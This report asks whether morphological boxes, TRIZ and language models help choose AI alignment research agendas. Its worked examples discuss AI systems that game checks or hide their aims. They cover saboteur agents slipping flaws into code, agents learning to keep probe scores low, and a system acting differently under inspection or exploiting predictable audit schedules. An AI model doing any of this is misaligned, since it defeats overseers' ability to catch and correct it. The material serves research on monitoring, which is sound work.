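# Can systematic idea-generation methods improve the choice of alignment research agendas?

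## What it means to choose an alignment research agenda well

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. They work in AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, and they disagree about what most needs doing. A newcomer planning the next five years, or a funder with a budget, has to choose among several dozen lines of research.

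Other fields have systematic methods for generating ideas. An engineer may draw up a morphological box, a table that lists the dimensions of a problem and the options for each, in order to consider every combination at least briefly. In TRIZ, a method of invention that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller drew from patents, the user restates a problem as a contradiction and looks up principles that resolved similar ones. More recently, language models have become able to generate hundreds of research hypotheses. Whether these methods would lead alignment researchers to better or more neglected directions than they find unaided depends first on what "better" and "neglected" mean, and both are harder to define in alignment than in most fields.

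### Alignment and its agendas

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment in its glossary as "creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. This is adequate as a working definition, but it covers aims that can conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings. In the first, an AI system is aligned if it reliably does the task its user sets. In the second, a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. The third and oldest, associated with the first uses of the phrase around 2016, concerns future systems that might pursue goals contrary to human interests and escape human control.

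Work that makes language models state fewer falsehoods counts as progress towards reliability, and probably towards less misinformation. But Jha and colleagues point out that a researcher who worries about AI takeover may object to it, because it makes systems more competent without making their goals any safer. No method of generating ideas can settle that dispute, so two people could use the same method, arrive at the same agenda and reasonably disagree about whether the method had worked.

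A research agenda here means a line of work that people pursue over months or years, with a problem, an approach and a reason to expect the approach to help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition of an annual catalogue, groups work by agenda and gives most entries a "theory of change", which is the reason to expect the approach to help. The boundaries between agendas are loose, and the catalogue's *Methodology* page says that many papers from many organisations can form one agenda because they share similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

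Three examples give an idea of the range.

- **Interpretability.** Training sets the numbers inside a neural network, and nobody designs the computation that results. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks split one into interacting components, describe what each computes, and check the description by interfering with the component. Someone with the full circuit diagram, they hope, could predict what a model will do in a new situation, or find a goal it conceals.
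- **Scalable oversight.** *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* uses this name for work on keeping systems aligned when people cannot practically check their outputs. In the version known as debate, AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. The bet is that a true claim is, in the long run, easier to argue for convincingly than a false one.
- **Agent foundations.** This is mathematics and philosophy. Its researchers try to say exactly what an agent, an abstraction or an optimiser is, to prove what an aligned one could and could not be like, and eventually to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on and change themselves.

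An interpretability researcher can get a result on a current model within weeks. A theorem in agent foundations may be correct but useless unless someone builds the kind of system it describes. Ranking the two therefore depends on which kinds of AI systems one expects to be built.

### Candidates, choices and single experiments

Choosing an agenda takes two steps that people usually treat as one: producing candidates (idea generation) and deciding which to pursue (idea selection). Anthropic's Alignment Science team compiled its *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* by asking its members to describe open problems or directions they thought important, then sorting the answers into categories. The team used no structured method to generate ideas, and the list could not include a direction that none of its members had thought of. For the Singapore priorities, the organisers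 started from proposals in the International AI Safety Report and similar exercises, then revised the draft over several rounds with more than 100 participants, looking for points of broad consensus. Selecting by consensus makes sense if governments are to share a list, but it is a poor way to find neglected work, since a direction that few people know or believe in is unlikely to win broad agreement.

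Morphological boxes, TRIZ and language models mainly affect the first step, generating candidates. A longer list helps if it contains better candidates and somebody can identify them. If nobody can, the extra candidates are useless or even harmful. The value of generating more ideas therefore depends on how well early judgments predict later results.

Agendas also differ from experiments in scale. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that people can name each one. Arb Research lists 44 outputs on this work for a single year and estimates that 50 to 100 people do it. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for the tools on practical tasks and announced that it was giving them lower priority. Another title in the catalogue says that the bubble has popped but the tools are still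 promising. A single experiment can clearly fail, but judging whether an agenda has failed requires weighing dozens of experiments and what the people involved might otherwise do with their time. A method that produces good experiments therefore does not necessarily produce good agendas.

### Better and more neglected

In this report, a better agenda is one that yields more progress on alignment per unit of effort, and a neglected agenda is one that receives too little work relative to its promise. Some simple algebra shows how the second definition depends on the first.

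The case for working on neglected agendas rests on diminishing returns. Suppose progress on an agenda grows with the logarithm of the work put into it, a common assumption where easy results come first, so that *P* = *k* ln *R*, where *P* is progress, *R* is the number of researchers and *k* is how promising the agenda is. One more researcher then adds roughly *k*/*R*. If two agendas are equally promising and one has 100 people while the other has 5, an extra person achieves about twenty times as much on the smaller one.

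But the two are seldom equally promising. If researchers and funders already move towards good work, *R* will be large where *k* is large, and the small agenda may be small because it is less promising. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes this argument about charitable causes: the more other funders share one's values, the less one can infer from a lack of funding, and in the extreme case one can infer nothing. In the example, the extreme case occurs when the agenda with 5 people is one-twentieth as promising as the agenda with 100. An agenda is therefore neglected if its *k*/*R* is well above the field's average. An unexplored direction with a *k* near zero doesn't count as neglected.

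Nobody can observe *k*. What people can measure is how little work there is, and they have done so in at least three ways.

**Headcount** is the most direct measure. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. For single agendas, Arb Research estimates 100 to 200 people on reverse-engineering neural networks and 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Arb's figures are rough, based on about two hours of work per entry, and they depend heavily on whom one counts. For example, Arb also lists more than 500 people as working "in some sense" on iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models after training at most large AI companies, and that agenda alone would account for most of the 600.

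**Absence from the literature** is easier to measure at scale. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The models labelled 2,182 of them as safety research, and the share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva was most concerned that only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race and none made it central. Such counts depend on the definitions used, as Silva acknowledges, and they omit work published elsewhere, including much of agent foundations, which appears as posts on internet forums. Arb Research does read the forums, but admits that it still captures mostly "legible work on legible problems".

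The remaining measure is **distance from what current researchers are likely to propose**. This is the measure closest to what idea-generation methods promise, and to a complaint about too little independent thought raised in the expert interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) quantified this distance. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas and trained a model to judge how well a given combination of ideas fits an author's past work. A combination counts as "available" if it fits the past work of a group of authors, not just one unusually versatile person. A separate model scores whether the combination is coherent, because random combinations are also far from what anyone would propose, and most of them are nonsense.

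Measures of neglect can disagree. Pragmatic interpretability, which applies light tools such as probes to immediate safety problems, has 30 to 60 people and 3 listed outputs in Arb Research's catalogue. Natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds might arrive at the same concepts, has 1 to 10 people and 10 outputs. Natural abstractions is therefore more neglected by headcount, and pragmatic interpretability by published work. But the low output count for pragmatic interpretability may only reflect how the catalogue divides the work, since it lists 19 more outputs under "other interpretability", with the same names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people. Natural abstractions would probably also look neglected on the measure of distance, because many conference authors already work with probes and few work with its kind of theory. None of these numbers shows whether either agenda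 deserves more people.

### Why nobody can simply check

In most applied research, a bad choice eventually shows up because the product does not work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment is different. Researchers ultimately want to know whether an advanced system will act against human interests once deployed, but they cannot safely deploy one to find out. Instead, they study stand-ins such as tests of honesty, weaker models and signals inside a network. They then have to judge what the results imply about the advanced system, and experts can be systematically wrong in such judgments.

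Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physics recovered from that error because Michelson and Morley could run their experiment in 1887 and Einstein could publish special relativity in 1905. An equally confident mistake in alignment might be discovered only after a dangerous system was in use. The paper is mainly about handing alignment research over to AI agents, but in a footnote they name another task that is hard to supervise, steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions, which is what choosing agendas involves.

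Choosing well is even harder because agendas take years and the systems they are for keep changing. Anthropic's team writes that worlds in which AI poses a catastrophic risk "will have been radically transformed by AI development", and it counts finding useful work to do today among its central challenges. The list of options also changes, and Arb Research reworks its taxonomy every year.

Researchers see very little output from agendas their field turned down, so popular agendas accumulate evidence in their favour simply because people work on them. The *Methodology* page has a "graveyard" heading for agendas known to be inactive. An agenda may end up there because its central idea was wrong or because its two researchers took other jobs, and the two cases look the same from outside.

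### The experiment one would want

If practicality were no concern, one would recruit a few hundred alignment researchers and randomly assign them to find an agenda using a morphological box, TRIZ, candidates from a language model, or, as a control, no prescribed method. Everyone would get the same time and money. Within each group, half the researchers would choose from their candidates by their own judgment, and the rest would draw one by lot. Drawing lots would separate the effect of generating ideas from the effect of selecting them, and would show what becomes of ideas that people would have rejected. After five or ten years, judges who did not know which method had produced each agenda would assess what it had achieved.

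With 50 researchers to a group, the trial would need 200 people, a third of the technical field on the 2025 estimate, and it might still be too small. Suppose that one agenda in fifty matters a great deal and that a method doubles those odds. The control group would then produce one success on average and the treated group two, but about four times in ten the treated group would, by chance, produce no more successes than the control group. Researchers would also talk to one another across groups, and the judges would still be assessing proxies for alignment.

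The evidence therefore comes from studies that use only one part of this design. Laboratory experiments use random assignment, but their participants work for minutes or hours on small problems, and raters score the ideas instead of anyone carrying them out. Publication studies follow real scientists over whole careers, usually measuring success by citations, but the scientists chose their own strategies, so the bold ones may differ from the cautious ones in talent or job security. Comparisons of human and machine ideas can hide each idea's source from expert judges, but most stop at the proposal, before anyone knows whether the idea works.

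Computer searches of the literature can be tested against later papers. Artiles and colleagues built their scores from papers published before 2025 and checked whether the scores picked out combinations that appeared in 2025. A hit shows that researchers soon pursued that combination, which is weak evidence for a method meant to find what they would miss. AI-scientist systems, which use language models to propose hypotheses, test them and write up the results, carry ideas through to an outcome, mostly on problems where a computer can score the answer. Experiments in which AI agents work on alignment problems also produce outcomes that a computer can score. They are quick and easy to randomise, but somebody has to pick a numerical target in advance. Programmes that fund overlooked directions follow real agendas over years, but they rarely have a control group, and a success may owe more to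 the people they hired than to how they found the idea.

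## How morphological boxes and TRIZ work, applied to an alignment problem

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky devised the morphological box. In his *Halley lecture* (1948), he described his aim as a "schematic perspective over all of the possible solutions" of a large problem. People would still have to choose among the solutions because time and money are limited, but he expected them to choose more rationally if they could see the whole range.

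Tom Ritchey revived and extended the method at Sweden's defence research agency in the 1990s. Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, quotes the five steps that Zwicky set out in his main book on the subject. In paraphrase:

1. State the problem concisely.
2. Find all the dimensions that might matter to a solution.
3. Build the box, by listing the options for each dimension. One option from each dimension makes a combination, and the box contains every combination.
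4. Examine all the combinations against the purpose.
5. Pick the best ones and put them into practice, which usually requires a further box.

Ritchey illustrates this with a small box adapted from Zwicky's work on engines. Its three dimensions are the forms in which energy starts, travels and ends up. Each has the same five options (kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal and nuclear), so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. Kinetic to electrical to chemical is a hydroelectric dam that charges a battery. Chemical to thermal to kinetic is a combustion engine that spins a flywheel. The user asks whether a machine exists for each of the other 123 combinations and, if not, what prevents it.

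The fourth step soon becomes unmanageable. When the Swedish government was reconsidering its bomb shelters after the Cold War, Ritchey's agency drew a box with ten dimensions and more than 100,000 combinations. Even a smaller version with six dimensions had 2,304.

### Checking pairs instead of combinations

Cross-consistency assessment avoids this problem by judging pairs of options. Ritchey credits Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland with developing it independently. In the shelter study, one option gave everybody in Sweden the same quality of shelter, and another built shelters only in the largest cities. These options contradict each other, so analysts can discard every combination that contains both without checking its other entries.

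*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) shows how to count the combinations in a morphological box and the pairs of options to judge. If a box has *n* dimensions with *v*₁, *v*₂, … *v*ₙ options, it has *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ combinations. The number of pairs is the sum of *v*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ over every two dimensions *i* and *j*. Adding a dimension therefore multiplies the number of combinations but only adds to the number of pairs. With four options per dimension, going from five dimensions to nine raises the combinations from 1,024 to 262,144 and the pairs from 160 to 576.

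For each pair, the group asks whether the two options can coexist. Ritchey normally marks a pair as a good fit, as possible but doubtful, or with an X to strike it out. An X can be based on logic, on what people know about the world, or on values. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2002) asks groups to leave value judgments until last, so that they establish what is possible before they argue about what is desirable.

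### A box for supervising AI systems

Suppose a small group of alignment researchers wants a new line of work on supervision and asks how somebody can notice that an AI system is going wrong in time to correct it. It might draw this box, though another group would draw a different one.

| Source of supervision | Stage of intervention | Evidence | Assumed failure | Type of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
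| People | Pretraining | Actions | Honest error | Chat assistant |
| A weaker, trusted model | Fine-tuning | Written reasoning | Gaming the check | Lone agent |
| Fellow agents | Testing before release | Internal activity | Concealed aims | Team of agents |
| Automatic tests | Deployment | | | |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning is the later training that shapes its behaviour. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A system games a check if it scores well without doing the job. It has concealed aims if it hides a goal and behaves well until it can act on that goal.

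The box has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. The two four-option dimensions give 16 pairs of options to judge. The six pairings of a four-option dimension with a three-option one give 72 more, and the three pairings of three-option dimensions give 27, for a total of 115.

A chat assistant that works alone has no fellow agents, so the group strikes the pairing of "chat assistant" with "fellow agents". This removes 36 combinations, because the other dimensions vary in 4 × 3 × 3 ways. The group strikes the pairing of "lone agent" with "fellow agents" for the same reason, which removes another 36. Fellow agents also cannot supervise pretraining, because the team does not exist yet. That pair occurs in 27 combinations, but the first two strikes already removed 18 of them, so this one removes only 9.

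After these three strikes, 351 combinations remain, or 81%. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that a typical box shrinks by 90% or even 99%. To match the lower figure the group would have to strike about 24 of its 115 pairs. (Each combination contains ten pairs, so if a fraction *f* of the pairs goes at random, about (1 − *f*)¹⁰ of the combinations survive, and that is 10% when *f* is 0.21.)

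The group will find it hard to justify striking out 24 pairs. It might consider striking the pair of automatic tests and internal activity, since nobody knows how to write by hand a test that recognises dishonesty in a network's internal numbers, but a research agenda may exist to make such a test possible. Striking whatever is impossible today makes sense for a rescue service, as in Ritchey's longest example, because it has to plan with the equipment it can get. In research, it would delete some of the most valuable combinations. Ritchey allows a "wild card" flag for pairs that depend on emerging technology, and the group should probably use it here. It might use another of his flags, "possible, but unrealistically expensive", for the pair in which people watch a whole team of agents.

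A group may also be tempted to strike two pairs because of the same problem. Somebody may argue that people cannot catch concealed aims, because a system that hides its aims acts just as a good one would. That objection is about using actions as evidence. If the group strikes the pair "people" and "concealed aims", it also loses the combinations in which people look at internal activity, where the objection does not apply. Ritchey warns about this mistake and tells groups to ask whether the connection between each pair of dimensions is direct.

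So consistency alone does not narrow this box much. Ritchey finds the same with scenarios of the long-term future, where people can rule out little with confidence. He calls such boxes "hyper-coherent" and does not regard them as faulty. But they leave somebody choosing an agenda with hundreds of candidates and no ranking. Judging 115 pairs at two minutes each takes about four hours. Judging the 351 remaining candidates would take more than a week of full-time work even at ten minutes each, which is a short time to judge an agenda.

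The four hours may still be worthwhile, because judging pairs exposes vague definitions. At the pair of pretraining and written reasoning, somebody will ask whether "evidence" means what the supervisor sees at that stage or what the researchers later use to decide whether the intervention worked. A model early in pretraining writes no useful reasoning, but researchers could change its pretraining and read the finished model's reasoning, so the group cannot mark the pair until it settles what the word means. Ritchey calls this effect a "garbage detector" and treats the first attempt at the pairs as part of designing the box.

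### One combination as a research question

One combination in the box is fellow agents, deployment, internal activity, concealed aims and a team of agents. It describes a deployed team whose members monitor one another's internal activity for signs of a hidden goal. This is an example of the "strange and novel combinations" that Ritchey asks users to keep an open mind about while they strike out the rest.

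A combination is a string of labels, so someone has to turn it into a question. One possible question is whether agents can notice a disloyal teammate sooner if they see a readout of its internal activity than if they see only its messages and actions.

To test it, researchers could set up teams of five agents that write software together, and train one member of each team to slip a flaw into the shared code. In some teams, the other four would see only messages and code. In others, they would also see a score from a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activity from separate examples of sabotage. A third set would get random scores, to show whether seeing any score makes agents more suspicious. In a fourth set, only a monitor outside the team would see the probe's scores. The researchers would compare how many saboteurs each arrangement caught at the same rate of false accusations,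 and how much work the teams finished.

Suppose a literature search finds nobody working on this. That could be for reasons unrelated to the direction's merit, since large teams of agents are recent and most people who study them don't study the insides of neural networks. If these reasons fully explained the gap, the direction would count as neglected.

But there are also good reasons not to pursue it. A company that runs a team of agents can read all their internal activity itself, so it has little need to show it to the agents. If the agents are copies of one model, they may share the hidden goal. Agents that see the readouts might also learn how to keep their own scores low. Peer supervision would be most useful where no single company controls the whole team, such as when agents from different developers trade with each other. But in that case, each developer has commercial reasons to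 keep its model's internals private.

The remaining argument for the combination is that teammates know the task, so they may be able to tell whether a high score reflects sabotage or just unusual work, which an outside monitor may not. The fourth arm of the experiment tests this. If the outside monitor did as well as the teammates, there would be little reason to pursue the combination. A sensible group would probably run the experiment once and build an agenda on it only if the teammates did clearly better. The box supplied the combination in seconds, and everything after that took ordinary knowledge of the field.

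### TRIZ

Genrich Altshuller began developing TRIZ, a Russian acronym for "theory of inventive problem solving", in 1946. He looked for what successful inventions had in common, rather than trying to lay out every possibility as Zwicky did. He went through some 200,000 patent abstracts and kept about 40,000 that he considered inventive.

*Inventive principle*, a page from MATRIZ, the international TRIZ association, explains that Altshuller concentrated on patents that resolved a contradiction and set aside those that merely optimised something. He found that similar contradictions in different industries had similar solutions, which he condensed into 40 inventive principles. They include dividing an object into independent parts, doing part of the work in advance, and putting a harmful factor to use.

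TRIZ distinguishes two kinds of contradiction. In an engineering contradiction, improving one feature makes another worse. Making a plate thicker, for example, makes it stronger but heavier. Altshuller drew up a matrix for these contradictions, using 39 engineering parameters such as speed, temperature, strength and ease of repair. The user finds the row for the parameter to improve and the column for the one that gets worse. The cell where they meet lists, by number, up to four principles that had often resolved that conflict.

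In a physical contradiction, a single feature needs to have two opposite values. For example, an aircraft needs wheels to land but has to be without them in flight. The user tries to separate the two demands. Retractable wheels separate them in time, and bifocal glasses, which need two strengths of lens, separate them in space. Lenses that darken only in sunlight separate them by condition. A bicycle chain separates them by scale, because each link is rigid but the whole chain is flexible.

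### Thorough checking against its cost

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to change the company's software, and wants experts to check the changes for mistakes and sabotage. More thorough checks catch more problems, but paying an expert for an afternoon may cost more than the change is worth.

Thoroughness and cost are not among the 39 parameters, but "measurement accuracy" is a reasonable substitute for thoroughness, and "loss of time" for cost. The cell for the conflict between these two parameters lists principles 24, 34, 28 and 32.

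Principle 24 is to use an intermediary. The company could have a cheap model read every change the agent makes and pass the suspicious ones to the experts. That is good advice, but researchers already study this in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from models that nobody trusts. Principle 34 is to discard parts that have done their job, so the company might drop a check that has caught nothing for a year. But the check would also catch nothing if the agent were concealing its aims, and dropping it would then help the agent.

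The other two principles need a more charitable reading. Principle 28 is to replace mechanical means with sensory ones or with electric and magnetic fields, which might at a stretch suggest reading a network's internal activity instead of its output. Principle 32 is to change an object's colour or its transparency, in the sense of how much light it lets through. The word "transparency" may make readers think of interpretability, but only if they already know about it.

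"Reliability" would have been an equally reasonable translation of thoroughness. Its cell against "loss of time" lists principles 10, 30 and 4: prepare things in advance, use flexible shells and thin films, and make a symmetrical object asymmetrical. The two lists have no principle in common, even though both translations describe the same problem. The answer therefore depends on the choice of translation, which the matrix cannot help with.

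An alignment researcher would do better to ignore the matrix and read through the 40 principles directly. Several suit the problem, such as adding feedback, or doing slightly less or slightly more than a full solution when the full solution is hard. Another is to replace one expensive object with many cheap ones that are worse in some respect, which might mean using several cheap models in place of one expert. Other principles, such as using thermal expansion, porous materials or ozone, come from physical engineering and don't obviously apply.

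Separation carries over best because it does not refer to materials. The physical contradiction is that checks must be thorough, to catch sabotage, and light, to be affordable. Separation in time would make checks thorough in an agent's first weeks and lighter afterwards. Separation in space would make them thorough only for the parts of the software that handle payments or passwords. Separation by condition would make them thorough only when a cheap monitor raised an alarm. Separation by scale would give each change a quick check, while experts studied the pattern over thousands of changes.

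All four make sense, but an AI system with concealed aims might exploit the first three. It might behave differently during inspections, and a fixed rule about where the checks are light would show it where to misbehave. Engineers seldom have to consider this, because a steel beam behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected.

The company could instead choose which changes to check at random. If experts check a fraction *q* of all changes, and recognise a bad change with probability *d* when they check it, the chance of catching at least one of *n* bad changes is 1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ. With *q* at 5% and *d* at 90%, the company would have about a 90% chance of catching an agent that made 50 bad changes, but a 4.5% chance of catching an agent that made one. Random checks therefore resolve the contradiction for frequent, minor sabotage, but not for a single disastrous act, which is the case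 people worried about AI takeover have in mind.

TRIZ produced some reasonable suggestions here, most of which the field already had. That is roughly what to expect from a method that reuses solutions that worked elsewhere, and a familiar solution can still be a good one. The larger problem for choosing agendas is that TRIZ starts with a contradiction somebody has already decided to resolve. It might improve an experiment within scalable oversight, but it can't compare scalable oversight with agent foundations.

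### Zwicky's discoveries and the firms' successes

Zwicky's own career is the best-known example used to promote the morphological box. In 1933 and 1934 he proposed that ordinary stars can collapse into neutron stars, and that these collapses cause supernovae and produce cosmic rays. Astronomers largely ignored the idea for thirty years, until they observed neutron stars. In 1933 he also calculated that the galaxies in one cluster were moving too fast for their visible mass to hold them together, which was early evidence for dark matter.

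In *The Power of Morphological Thinking* (2020), the physicist Freeman Dyson generously credits the discovery of dark matter to morphological thinking. He adds that Zwicky himself said this way of thinking led him to survey the sky with a small wide-angle telescope. By Zwicky's account, the survey found twenty supernovae between 1936 and 1941, and the telescope and ten years of work cost about $50,000.

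The dates do not fit very well. In his 1948 lecture, Zwicky said that scientists had perhaps first consciously applied the method "in its full extent" during the Second World War, years after he proposed neutron stars. *Remembering Zwicky* (1974), a pair of memorial essays in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, dates his interest in morphological research to 1933, so he may have been thinking this way before he had a formal procedure.

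*Catalogue of Selected Compact Galaxies and of Post-Eruptive Galaxies* (Zwicky and Zwicky, 1971) attributes the predictions of dwarf galaxies and neutron stars to "directed intuition", which it lists separately from the morphological box. Directed intuition meant reasoning from general principles to objects that nobody had seen. For example, if scattered matter attracts itself, it should form clumps of every size and density, including very small galaxies and very dense stars. Zwicky's dark matter result came from a calculation. It is hard to find a major astronomical discovery that he made by looking at an empty cell in a table.

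The box more plausibly deserves credit for Zwicky's work on engines. He told an Oxford audience that a systematic analysis of jet propulsion had led to "a whole series of remarkable jet engines". *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) reproduces a later version of the box with six dimensions and 576 types of engine. It also describes how the Norris brothers, English engineers, used the method to design the Bluebird cars and hydroplane, which set eight world speed records. In another example, three researchers at Xerox drew a box of computer input devices and used it to work out where in the box they were likely to find a better device than the mouse. Most combinations in these boxes mean something definite because engines and input devices consist of parts that a designer can swap, which is much less true of alignment agendas.

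Zwicky's failures deserve as much attention as his successes. In one of the memorial essays, the Caltech astronomer Jesse Greenstein recalled Zwicky's belief that if something could exist, nature would have produced it. That belief led Zwicky to extremely dense objects much like black holes, but also to "pygmy stars", which do not exist. Zwicky wrote that the whole morphological approach arose from his principle that no finite statement is absolutely true. From the same principle, he predicted that physicists would one day measure a particle's position and momentum together as accurately as they liked, which contradicts the uncertainty principle. He also spent part of 1940 urging the British to defend themselves with explosives hung in the air on long wires, a scheme that Dyson calls "a lamentable failure".

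In the foreword to *Morphological astronomy*, Zwicky (1957) set a good test for his method. He wrote that its users must convince sceptics with results that less systematic research would have missed, or reached only with far more resources. He believed he had done so, but he also apologised for drawing mostly on his own work, because nobody else had yet applied the method constructively. Dyson repeats an old joke that the method is infallible if your name is Zwicky. Since Zwicky was the only user and was exceptionally inventive, nobody can tell how much of his success came from the method.

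Dyson's counterexample is Theodore Taylor, who learned the method from Zwicky and became the leading designer of small nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. Taylor then used it to choose a design for a spacecraft propelled by small nuclear bombs, a project that ended after the 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space. A second gifted user adds to the evidence for the method, but Dyson picked Taylor because he had succeeded.

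Claims for TRIZ in industry have the same problem on a larger scale. The usual example is Samsung. Accounts in the business press credit TRIZ with 50 of the company's patents in 2003 and with saving it more than $100 million through one project on DVD players. These figures may well be right, but to judge what TRIZ contributed, we would also need to know how many projects used it and failed, and what the same engineers would have invented without it. If a company trains 10,000 engineers in a method that has no effect, and one engineer in a hundred makes a valuable invention in a given year, the company will have 100 success stories within a year. Experiments that randomly assign people to a method avoid this problem.

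Surveys of published applications are subject to selection bias. Álvarez and Ritchey cover some 80 articles, enough to show that people in many fields have found the morphological box usable. But they say they chose relevant examples and did not try to be exhaustive, and a team whose box led nowhere has little reason to write an article about it.

### Choosing the dimensions

The main objection to the morphological box is that the hard thinking has to be done before the box exists. A list of wall materials for a house can include steel only after somebody has invented steel and thought of building with it. Ritchey concedes that the output of such an analysis is no better than its input. A similar objection applies to TRIZ, since the user has to see the contradiction before using the method.

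This is a serious problem for the alignment box above, because all 432 of its combinations involve somebody supervising an AI system. The box leaves out agent foundations and any proposal to build a different sort of system that would need less supervision. A researcher could work through every combination without meeting either idea, and might come away more confident that nothing was missing. To include them, somebody would have to think of a dimension such as "how the system gets its goals", and that person would already have had the insight the box was meant to produce.

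Ritchey replies that nobody should treat the first box as final. Groups redraw it repeatedly, and the changes take little work. A fourth type of system would add 144 combinations to the alignment box and 14 more pairs to judge. A sixth dimension with two options would double the combinations to 864 and add 34 pairs.

A box also makes the assumptions behind it visible. Two researchers may agree for months that supervision is important before they discover that one is worried about honest errors and the other about concealed aims. If they have to fill in a column headed "assumed failure", they will find out in the first hour. The box and the marks on its pairs are a record, so an outsider can ask why the group struck out a particular pair or notice that a column is missing.

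This reply works only if someone in the room or someone reading the record does not share the assumption. A group of supervision researchers would probably find nothing odd about the box above. Ritchey insists on an impartial outside facilitator, which helps with vague definitions, but a facilitator who does not know the field is unlikely to notice that agent foundations is missing. His agency has also given identical boxes to different groups and compared their judgments. Ritchey found the comparisons useful but gives no figures for how far the groups agreed. Because the groups all started from the same dimensions, the exercise could not show how much the results depend on which dimensions are chosen.

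A better exercise for alignment would be to have several groups from different schools of thought state the same problem and draw their own boxes without seeing one another's. A dimension that appeared in only one box would be worth discussing at length. Researchers could instead take the dimensions from data, as Artiles and colleagues did when they extracted recurring ideas from thousands of papers, but a computer that learns from a literature can only recombine what is already in it.

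## Controlled experiments on structured idea generation by people

In a typical experiment on design methods, a few dozen engineering students get a problem and about half an hour to solve it. Some use a method they have just learned, others use a different one or none, and judges score the resulting sketches. Unlike the stories about Zwicky and Samsung, such experiments can separate a method's effect from the talent of the people who use it.

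### Brainstorming in groups

A method can stay popular for decades and still fail when tested, as brainstorming did. The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who promoted brainstorming in the 1950s, told groups to withhold criticism, welcome wild ideas, build on one another's suggestions and aim for quantity. He believed the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

A fair test compares a group of people who talk together with an equal number who work separately. The researchers pool the separate lists and remove duplicates. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe counted 22 experiments of this kind. In 18 of them, the people working separately produced more ideas. The other four, which all used groups of only two, found no difference.

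Diehl and Stroebe then ran their own experiments to find out why. The main cause was that only one person can talk at a time. In the experiment that showed this, participants sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas aloud, while lights showed when somebody else was speaking. Participants who had to wait for the others to finish produced about as few ideas as ordinary groups, while those who saw the same lights but could ignore them did about as well as people working alone. Group members' tendency to leave the work to others and their fear of looking foolish accounted for little of the loss.

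Group members can avoid waiting for a turn to speak by writing their ideas down. In the 6-3-5 method, for example, six people each write three ideas in five minutes and then pass their sheets on. *An Experimental Study of Group Idea Generation Techniques* (2011) examined methods like this and found that people took a significant number of ideas from their teammates. The quality of a team's concepts also improved as the team developed more of them. So other people's ideas help, as long as nobody has to stop thinking to hear them.

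This is useful for alignment research regardless of the merits of the other methods. Anthropic's Alignment Science team asked its members for research directions and then sorted the answers, which is a good arrangement if the members wrote their answers before discussing them. A group that draws a morphological box together is closer to the arrangement that fails, and would probably do better if each member first listed dimensions alone.

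### How researchers score ideas

Most experiments on design methods use some version of four measures that Shah, Smith and Vargas-Hernandez proposed in 2003. Quantity is the number of distinct ideas. To score variety, judges sort one person's ideas into a tree that branches first by physical principle and then by finer differences. Two ideas that work on different principles add much more to the score than two that differ only in detail. Quality is the judges' rating of whether an idea is feasible and how well it would do the job.

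Researchers usually measure a solution's novelty by its rarity among the ideas that participants produced. If *T* is the number of ideas in the pool and *C* is the number that share a given solution, that solution scores 10 × (*T* − *C*)/*T*. For example, if 60 of 100 designs use an electric motor for power and 2 use a falling weight, the motor scores 4 and the weight scores 9.8. A solution can therefore score highly because no other participant thought of it, even if it appears in standard textbooks.

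Other researchers ask experts to rate novelty by impression. One team scored nearly 1,000 engineering ideas both ways, and the two approaches gave similar quality ratings but negatively related novelty ratings. So when two experiments both report that a method raised novelty, the word can mean almost opposite things. Neither approach measures how neglected a research direction is.

### TRIZ against other methods

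*Systematic Ideation Effectiveness Study of TRIZ* (Vargas Hernandez, Schmitt and Okudan, 2013) compared people who used TRIZ with a control group who generated ideas however they liked. The TRIZ users produced slightly fewer ideas, but more novel and varied ones. One would expect fewer ideas if looking up TRIZ principles takes time, and more novel and varied ideas if the principles come from unrelated industries.

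The experiment measured quantity, novelty and variety but not quality. This omission matters because a small drop in average quality can cancel the gain from a wider spread in quality. Suppose the true values of a person's ideas follow a bell curve, and the person always picks the best one. The best of 10 ideas will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a method cuts the list to 8 ideas but makes their values 20% more spread out, the best will on average be 1.42 of the new, larger standard deviations above the mean, which equals 1.71 of the old ones. The method gains 0.17 old standard deviations, but lowering the average idea's value by the same amount would cancel that gain. A drop of that size would be easy to miss even in an experiment that measured quality. People also don't always pick their best idea, which further reduces the gain from a wider spread.

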